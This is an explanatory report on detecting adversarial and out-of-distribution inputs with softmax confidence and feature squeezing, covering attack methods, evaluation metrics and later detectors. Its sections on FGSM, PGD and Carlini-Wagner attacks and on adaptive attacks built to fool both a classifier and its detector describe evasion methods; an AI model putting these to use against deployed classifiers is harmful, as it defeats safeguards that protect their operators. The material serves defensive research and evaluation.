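# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs with softmax confidence and feature squeezing

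## Classifiers, deceptive inputs and the job of a detector

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into a thousand kinds of object or film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they return an answer for every input, even one that fits none of the classes. A network trained on handwritten digits will label the letter Q as a digit. A detector is an extra component that catches such cases. It computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

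Later detectors are usually compared with two simple ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed rejecting inputs for which the classifier's highest class probability is low. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed coarsening the image and rejecting the input if the classifier's prediction changes much.

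Both methods detect suspect inputs without changing the trained classifier, so the system can refuse an input instead of labelling it. What happens after a refusal depends on the setting. Xu and colleagues give the examples of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects a manipulated input and an online service that uses rejections to identify malicious clients. Earlier defences tried to make the classifier label manipulated images correctly. Most of them failed, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give that difficulty as the reason researchers turned to detection. Detection looks easier because the system doesn't have to find the correct label, but the classifier is still as vulnerable as before to any input the detector misses.

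### From logits to probabilities

A neural network passes an input x through a series of layers. The last layer before the output produces one number for each of the K classes, z₁ to z_K. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, they sum to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest pᵢ. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first logit rises from 2 to 4, the probability of its class increases to about 94%. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

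Because softmax exponentiates the logits, it turns a modest lead for one class into a near-certainty, and an input that resembles none of the classes can still produce such a lead. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. A softmax probability is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the prediction is right, although it may still help rank inputs from more to less trustworthy.

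### Three kinds of input to reject

Classifiers get some inputs wrong even when they are ordinary and come from the same source as the training data. The network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, misclassified about 5% of the test images. Their network for the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, misclassified about 21%. A good detector would pass misclassified inputs to a person, as a medical system should with a difficult case.

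Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source than the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) divides them into two kinds, semantic shift and covariate shift. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a new category, such as a bicycle shown to a network that was not trained on bicycles. Under covariate shift, the categories stay the same but other features of the input change. Rejecting the bicycle is clearly right because every available label is wrong, but rejection is less clearly right under covariate shift, where the classifier may well still classify the input correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested both kinds. They held back some news subjects when training a text classifier and used them as OOD inputs. They also gave product reviews, which can still be labeled "positive" or "negative", to a classifier trained on film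 reviews.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier that labeled the original correctly gets it wrong. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that adversarial images fool classifiers far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

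Adversarial examples need a different kind of test because only they come from an opponent. For ordinary mistakes and OOD inputs, a tester can collect a sample, run the detector and count how many it catches. The result should hold as long as future inputs resemble the sample, though nobody can sample every possible source of OOD data. An attacker can study the system first and will then choose whichever kind of input the detector handles worst. A detection rate for adversarial examples therefore depends on the attack that produced them, and means little unless that attack is known. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging example available.

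### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers use three definitions of "slightly altered." Each is based on the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original image x and the altered image x′, with brightness usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however large the differences.
- The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance: square each difference, add them up, take the square root.
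- The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on which of the three distances is used. In an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. Turning four black pixels white gives distances of 4, 2 and 1. The second change is smaller by L0 and L2 but ten times larger by L∞. All three distances are used to approximate how similar two images look to a person, but none matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

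The perturbation bound, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen distance. An ε value can only be interpreted if its distance and scale are known. Kurakin and colleagues measure brightness from 0 to 255, so their ε of 16 is about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. What counts as a small change also depends on the images. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after an L∞ change of 0.25 or more, while attacks on colour photographs often succeed with changes of 0.01 or less.

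### The standard attacks

Most attacks rely on the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it, using the gradient to decide whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value.

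The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y the true class, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by ε. These small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence on those errors was 97.6%, so a detector that relies on low confidence to find errors could miss many of them.

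A single gradient step takes little computation but is crude. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues repeats it many times with a small step size, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is the same procedure started from a random point inside the allowed region; "projected" refers to pulling the image back into that region after each step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. When Xu and colleagues attacked 100 MNIST digits with an L∞ change of about 0.30, single-step FGSM succeeded on 46% and BIM on 91%.

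Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix ε and do as much damage as they can within it, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. Let g be the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. The L2 version of the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(g, −κ)

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, g is positive while some other class leads and negative once t leads. When t leads by κ (kappa), the second term reaches its floor of −κ, so a larger lead doesn't lower the loss any further, but shrinking the change still does. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack finds it by binary search. Using logits matters because, near an ordinary image, the probability of the wrong class is so close to 0 that its gradient almost vanishes, while the logits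 still have a usable gradient.

Kappa (κ), the confidence margin, matters for both detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that at κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong class, and a slight change may tip it back. A detector that alters the image and checks whether the prediction changes should therefore catch such examples easily. Raising κ pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, which generally requires a larger change to the image. It also raises the wrong class's softmax probability. With ten classes, a logit lead of 5 over every other class guarantees a probability of at least 94%, and a lead of 10 guarantees more than 99.9%. A test that uses only κ = 0 can thus make a weak detector look strong.

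CW also has L0 and L∞ versions. The feature-squeezing experiments also use JSMA, which makes large changes to a few carefully chosen pixels, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest L2 change that leads to any wrong class. For an attack with a fixed ε, the main result is the share of images on which it succeeds. An attack that minimises the change often has a success rate close to 100%, so the useful measure of a defence is how much it increases the average distance between the original and altered images.

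### Static and adaptive attacks

As described so far, these attacks all ignore the detector. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues call an attacker static if they are unaware of any defence and use existing methods against the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to fool both the classifier and the detector. In practice, the adaptive attacker usually writes a new loss that is low only when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the input, then minimises it with the same kind of gradient search.

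Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has the detector's parameters, from one with limited knowledge, who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but not its parameters. The second attacker can train a similar system, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real one. This often works because adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others, so keeping a detector's details secret gives only limited protection.

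A detector that fails the static test can be ruled out, but passing is only weak evidence that it works, because this is the easiest test a detector can face. Researchers were slow to adopt harder tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks was close to zero in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The two detectors in this report date from the beginning of that period.

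### Scoring a detector

Once the threshold is set, two rates measure a detector's performance. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it rejects. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples, or of OOD inputs, that it rejects. Xu and colleagues separately count attempted attacks that fail to change the classifier's answer, because rejecting one may give early notice of an attack, but letting it through does no harm.

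The detection rate and the false positive rate are informative only together, since a detector that rejects every input has a detection rate of 100%. Overall accuracy is a poor summary because harmful inputs are usually rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial. A detector that never rejects any input is 99.9% accurate. One with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 9 of the 10 but also rejects about 500 legitimate inputs, so nearly all of its alarms are false.

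Moving the threshold to raise the detection rate also tends to raise the false positive rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen input of the other. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

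A small case can be worked by hand. Let the score be the classifier's highest probability, so that legitimate inputs ought to score higher. Three legitimate inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD inputs score 0.90 and 0.60. That makes six pairs of one legitimate and one OOD input. The inputs at 0.99 and 0.95 each beat both OOD inputs, which is four pairs in the right order. The one at 0.70 beats 0.60 but loses to 0.90. Five pairs of six are in order, so the AUROC is 83%. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

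The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave it at 83%. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales. A thousandfold increase in the number of legitimate inputs, with the same spread of scores, would also leave it unchanged. Because the AUROC doesn't reflect how rare the harmful inputs are, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of harmful inputs.

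An operator has to pick one threshold. To catch both OOD inputs in the example, the detector must reject everything up to 0.90, including one of the three legitimate inputs. If the operator must accept every legitimate input, the threshold has to be between 0.60 and 0.70, and the detector catches only one of the two OOD inputs.

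## Scoring an input by its highest softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector scores an input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier already computes for the predicted class.

Classifiers that can abstain are much older than this detector. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, credit their definition to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the idea on neural networks for images, text and speech. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed how to evaluate such detectors with existing datasets.

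### Building the detector

1. Train the classifier in the usual way and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run it on legitimate inputs that it did not see in training, and record the MSP of each.
3. Decide what share of legitimate inputs the detector may reject, and set the threshold at the matching score.
4. For each new input, compute the logits, apply softmax and take the largest probability. Return the predicted class if this MSP reaches the threshold, and reject the input otherwise.

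If dⱼ is the winning class's lead over class j in the logits, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Take a classifier with three classes. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give leads of 3 and 4, and the MSP is 1 / (1 + 0.050 + 0.018), or 0.94. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give leads of 1 and 2, and the MSP is 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 0.135), or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the first input and rejects the second, although the classifier predicts the same class for both.

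A threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing for every classifier. With K classes, the MSP can't fall below 1/K, so its minimum is 0.5 for two classes and 0.01 for a hundred. The threshold should therefore be chosen from data. Suppose the operator has 1,000 held-out legitimate inputs and can tolerate a false positive rate of 5%. Sorting their scores from lowest to highest and placing the threshold just above the fiftieth gives that rate on the sample. The rate on new legitimate inputs will differ a little by chance. Rabanser and Papernot give this error as roughly √(r(1 − r)/m) for a rate r and m held-out inputs, which is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and 2.2 with 100.

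A threshold based on scores for the training examples would reject too many new inputs, because those scores tend to be too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the probabilities of its predictions.

An operator may care more about errors among the accepted inputs than about the false positive rate. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe setting the threshold so that, for example, at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. This requires correct labels for the held-out inputs, and it works only while new inputs resemble them. Jaeger and colleagues tried an algorithm of this kind on CIFAR-100, using a learned confidence score instead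 of the MSP. The limit on errors held for ordinary test images but began to fail as the corruption applied to them increased. The operator also can't estimate the detection rate for OOD inputs from held-out legitimate data, since that rate depends on which OOD inputs arrive.

In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds every other by about 17, so the detector cannot rank inputs with leads larger than that. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of scores when they ran a vision transformer, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for catching the network's mistakes was 86% in 32-bit arithmetic and 95% in 64-bit. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax.

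### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the scores of good and bad inputs and reported the areas under the curves, without choosing a threshold. Their MNIST classifier was a small network with three layers of 256 units, and their CIFAR classifiers were wide residual networks, a strong design at the time. The text models were simpler, and some were linear classifiers on averaged word vectors.

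To measure how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) catches mistakes, they split each test set into inputs the classifier got right and inputs it got wrong, then calculated the MSP's AUROC for telling the two groups apart.

| Task | Test error | AUROC for mistakes | Average MSP of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
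| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 89% | 53% |
| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2.5% | 89% | 77% |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 7.6% | 91% | 62% |
| Parts of speech, newswire | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 89% | 69% |

On images, the AUROC fell as the classifier's error rate rose. This pattern was less consistent across the text tasks. The film-review classifier had the lowest AUROC of any classifier, though it made fewer errors than the CIFAR-100 network.

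For OOD detection, the legitimate inputs were test inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, and the OOD inputs came from another dataset or from subjects left out of training. Excluding misclassified test inputs makes the task somewhat easier, because they are the legitimate inputs most likely to have low scores.

| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average MSP of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
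| CIFAR-10 | SUN photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75% | 65% |
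| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire parts of speech | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire parts of speech | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

An OOD input's visual resemblance to the training data does not reliably predict whether the MSP will detect it. The MNIST detector separated handwritten characters from digits far better than it separated printed letters from digits, even though the handwritten characters look more like handwritten digits. Gaussian noise, which no person would mistake for a digit, was also harder to detect than the handwritten characters, while uniform random noise was easier, with an AUROC of 99%.

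The weakest result, 61% for weblogs, came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text. The detector had to decide whether each word, in its context, came from newswire or a blog. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that blogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and they mark the weblog dataset as unusually close to the training data. Blogs and newswire share many words and constructions, so the tagger's uncertainty does little to distinguish them. The result was still statistically distinguishable from chance, as were all the others, but a detector can meet that standard without being useful.

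Hendrycks and Gimpel adjusted the method for speech. They used a network that transcribed recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken English, into phones, the individual sounds of speech. At most moments a network of this type gives a special "blank" symbol high probability, whether the recording is normal or not, so they dropped that symbol's logit before applying softmax. They then mixed in recorded background noise, from places such as airports and restaurants, at a level where a person could still hear the speaker clearly. The network's transcription errors more than doubled. The AUROC was between 98% and 100% for detecting the noisy recordings and 85% for detecting Chinese speech.

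These networks are now a decade old, and Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to apply the MSP to their own classifiers instead of comparing new detectors with the 2016 figures. The MSP itself is less dated. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) found that a newer score had no clear advantage over it in sorting scientific abstracts into 176 subjects.

### A poor probability with a useful ranking

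The MNIST network gave Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%, higher than the 86% it gave to real digits that it misclassified. The score makes no sense as a probability of being right, because noise has no right label. But correctly classified digits mostly scored even closer to 100%, so the MSP still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's main conclusion from such cases is that the softmax probability is misleading when viewed alone, but comparing it with the scores of normal inputs is often enough to detect a problem.

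A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a classifier is from this. To compute it, researchers group predictions into bins by probability and find the absolute difference between the average probability and the share of correct predictions in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

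A detector that compares scores with a threshold needs good ranking, which is independent of calibration. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. The model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 catches every mistake. Conversely, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns 0.8 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because all its scores are tied.

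Real classifiers often have maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) that are too high overall but still tend to be lower on mistakes than on correct answers. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier had an average MSP of 98.1% on a sample where its accuracy was 92.4%, yet its AUROC for detecting mistakes was about 92%. Plaut and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 chat language models answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the models assigned probabilities that were too high, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated, but their MSPs were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% of the questions correctly and had an average AUROC of 86%, while Falcon 7B answered 29% correctly and had an AUROC of 52%, close to chance. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose an MSP threshold for abstaining that improved scores on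 a test where wrong answers lost points and abstentions did not.

A miscalibrated network can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident, meaning that their probabilities exceeded their accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that more recent image networks such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on ordinary test images. A threshold of 0.9 may therefore give a very different false positive rate on a new network than on an old one.

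#### What recalibration changes

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before softmax, with T chosen to fit held-out labelled data. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the calibration error of one CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling has a much smaller effect on a detector. At T = 2, the logits of the two inputs from the worked example become (2, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0), and their MSPs fall from 0.94 to 0.74 and from 0.67 to 0.51. The first input still scores higher, but the old threshold of 0.8 now rejects both, so anyone who recalibrates a classifier has to reset the threshold.

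Temperature scaling can change how the MSP ranks inputs when there are three or more classes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that it never changes the ranking, but this is true only for two classes, where the score depends on a single gap between logits. Rabanser and Papernot construct a counterexample with three classes. One input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the first scores higher, 0.58 against 0.51. At T = 3 the second scores higher, 0.43 against 0.41. The first input has two logits moderately below its highest, while the second has one very close to its highest and one far below. A high temperature shrinks all the gaps, which gives the more distant logits more weight.

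Such swaps rarely help much. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of three kinds of network but barely changed how well their confidence scores identified mistakes. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 lowered AUROC from 84% to 79%.

Calibration is still useful, because an operator who accepts only predictions with calibrated probabilities above 0.95 knows that at most 5% of them will be wrong. But this guarantee covers only inputs like those used for calibration. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted test images, temperature scaling made one network's calibration worse than it was without scaling. An input that belongs to none of the classes can't be labeled correctly, however high its MSP.

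#### Why bad inputs still score high

The ranking is informative but far from perfect, partly because of how the score is defined. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) points out that the MSP is by design the largest softmax output, so it tends to be high even when the prediction is wrong. When a classifier makes a mistake, the MSP is the probability it assigned to the wrong class it predicted.

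*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work that traces overconfidence on inputs far from the training data to another cause, the rectified linear units and similar functions that most modern networks apply between layers. These functions make the network piecewise linear. Along a straight line away from the data, the input eventually stays within one linear piece, where the logits change at a constant rate. The gaps between the logits then usually keep growing, and softmax turns large gaps into probabilities near 1. The MNIST network used a smoother function that behaves almost the same way for large values, so the same effect may help explain its high scores on noise.

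A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still miss many errors at a particular threshold. *Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types* (2025) looked at two networks that identify applications from internet traffic. About 60% of one network's mistakes and 40% of the other's would still have passed a threshold of 0.9.

### Why the precision-recall area depends on the mix

Hendrycks and Gimpel report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) alongside the AUROC. When the detector is used to find mistakes, recall is the share of mistakes it rejects, which is the detection rate. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are mistakes. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold.

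Unlike the ROC curve, a detector's precision depends on how common mistakes are. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 95% if half of all predictions are mistakes, but only 15% if 1% are.

A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong, at any threshold, so its AUPR is about equal to that share. An AUPR means little without this figure. For catching mistakes, the AUPR was 43% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would have scored 5%, and 62% on CIFAR-100, where it would have scored 21%. Much of the difference in AUPR comes from the CIFAR-100 network making four times as many mistakes, and the AUROC was higher on CIFAR-10. A classifier that is always wrong gives any detector a perfect AUPR for mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore ask researchers to report the classifier's accuracy as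 well, and Jaeger and colleagues observe that this AUPR is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier is least accurate.

The AUPR also depends on which kind of input the detector is meant to find. On the weblog task, it was 30% for finding blog words and 88% for finding newswire words, but the latter is only two points above the 86% that random guessing would reach. The AUROC is 61% in both directions, because swapping the two kinds and reversing the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

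### The abnormality module

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can detect an unusual input only if the input makes the classifier less confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second detector, the abnormality module, to show that a network's internal layers contain information that the softmax output lacks.

They start with a classifier and attach a decoder, a set of layers that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal activations. They train both together on normal data and then fix their weights. They then train more layers to tell normal training inputs from distorted copies, partly from the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. These layers output a score between 0 and 1 for how normal the input is, which replaces the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the detection score.

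The main test used TIMIT again, but with a different network, which took eleven short frames of audio and identified the phone in the middle one. Background noise barely raised its error rate, from 29.7% on clean speech to 30.4% on distorted speech. Its softmax probabilities also changed little, and the AUROC of the MSP was 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise. Detection had been almost perfect with the earlier speech network, whose error rate more than doubled under the same kinds of noise.

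The abnormality module reached an AUROC of 95% on restaurant noise and 98% on car noise. Its average AUROC across eight kinds of background noise and Chinese speech was 97%, compared with 80% for the MSP. The module had trained only on artificial white, brown and pink noise, so it had not memorised the sounds in the test. On MNIST, a module trained on blurred, rotated and noisy digits raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100%.

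The module requires additional training, and the designer has to choose distortions that carry over to the unusual inputs the system will meet. Whether the higher AUROC matters depends on what the detector is for. Jaeger and colleagues object that research on OOD detection usually aims to prevent classification errors but scores detectors on whether they spot any change in the data, harmful or not. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already argued that it may matter to know that an input is unusual even when it hardly confuses the network. An engineer looking for a faulty microphone, for example, would want the module. But in a system meant only to avoid wrong answers, rejecting all noisy speech would discard frames that the network labels correctly about 70% of the time, almost as often as clean speech.

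## Choosing between softmax confidence and later scores

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (4, 1, 0) and (12, 9, 8) both give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.94. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones, the MSP leaves out useful evidence. Later detectors use the size of the logits, use earlier layers, or require retraining the classifier. When nobody is attacking the system, the choice between the MSP and these detectors depends mostly on how closely the OOD inputs resemble the trained classes and whether the detector must also catch the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

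### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest alternative is the maximum logit, which skips softmax and uses the largest raw score. It is 4 for the first input above and 12 for the second, so a threshold of 8 would accept only the second.

The energy score combines all the logits:

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score is 4.07 for the first input and 12.07 for the second. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) describes energy scores as reinterpreting logits as unnormalised densities. On this reading, exp(zᵢ) is proportional to how common inputs like x are among training examples of class i. The sum of these values over all classes measures how common x is regardless of its class, so an OOD input should get a low value. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding 10 to every logit for one input raises its energy score by 10 without changing its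 probabilities, and therefore without changing the training loss.

The three scores are closely related, because the energy score equals the maximum logit minus log(MSP). Since the MSP is at least 1/K, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, which is 6.9 for a thousand classes. Energy and MSP can still disagree sharply. Logits of (12, 12, 8) give an energy score of 12.70, higher than either earlier input, but an MSP of only 0.50. Two classes have equally high logits, so an energy detector would accept this input as familiar even though the predicted label is little better than a coin toss.

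The maximum logit and the energy score cost almost nothing to compute, and neither has any settings to tune apart from the threshold.

ODIN keeps softmax but changes its inputs. It nudges every pixel by a small step ε in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class, and divides the logits by a temperature T:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

ODIN nudges each input in the direction that makes the classifier more confident, which is the fast gradient sign method run in reverse. It then scores the nudged input, x′, by its largest softmax probability, using the same temperature for both steps. ODIN relies on the nudge raising confidence more for legitimate inputs than for OOD inputs. The temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, can be as high as 1,000. At that temperature, the score ranks inputs by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit.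 That gap is 2.33 for both (4, 1, 0) and (12, 9, 8), so temperature alone does not recover the size of the logits. ODIN also needs a gradient computation and a second run of the network for every input.

### Distances between features

The earlier layers of a classifier extract a list of numbers called features from the input, and the last layer computes the logits from these features. A distance-based detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

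The Mahalanobis detector computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Writing e(x) for the features of x as a row vector, the score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, negated so that familiar inputs score higher. The covariance matrix rescales each direction by its usual variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the average in the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an input 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of 16.

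The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It stores the features of the training examples and scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest one. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 features per image. Storing them for the 1.2 million training photographs in ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, takes about 10 gigabytes, while the Mahalanobis detector needs about 25 megabytes for its averages and covariance matrix. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) add in *OpenOOD v1.5* that stored training features can expose private data, and that kNN is among the detectors that can slow a classifier by orders of magnitude.

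### Training with outliers

Outlier Exposure changes the classifier itself. During training, the network sees a second dataset of outliers and learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + α · CE(f(x′), u)

CE is the cross-entropy averaged over each dataset, x is a normal training example with label y, x′ is an outlier, u is the uniform distribution over the classes, and α sets the weight of the outlier term. After training, the detector can use the MSP as before. The extra computation happens during training, and someone has to find suitable outliers.

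The benefit depends heavily on how closely those outliers resemble the OOD inputs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Outlier Exposure raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on OOD photographs that resembled the training outliers, but only from 77.8% to 81.4% on less similar images of digits, textures and scenes. Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 10% on images that belonged to the trained classes but looked different from the training data. Synthetic outliers avoid the need to collect real ones. *BootOOD* (2025) uses them, and in its comparison on OOD images that looked similar to the training data, it outperformed every detector applied to an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

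### How tuning can flatter a detector

The MSP, maximum logit, energy score and single-layer Mahalanobis detector need no OOD examples. ODIN needs a temperature and a step size, and kNN needs a value of k. Developers usually choose these by trying several values on a sample of legitimate and OOD inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, some earlier work, including the original ODIN and Mahalanobis papers, tuned on the same OOD datasets used for the final test. Those results therefore show how well a detector performs when its designer can tune it on the kind of OOD inputs it will face.

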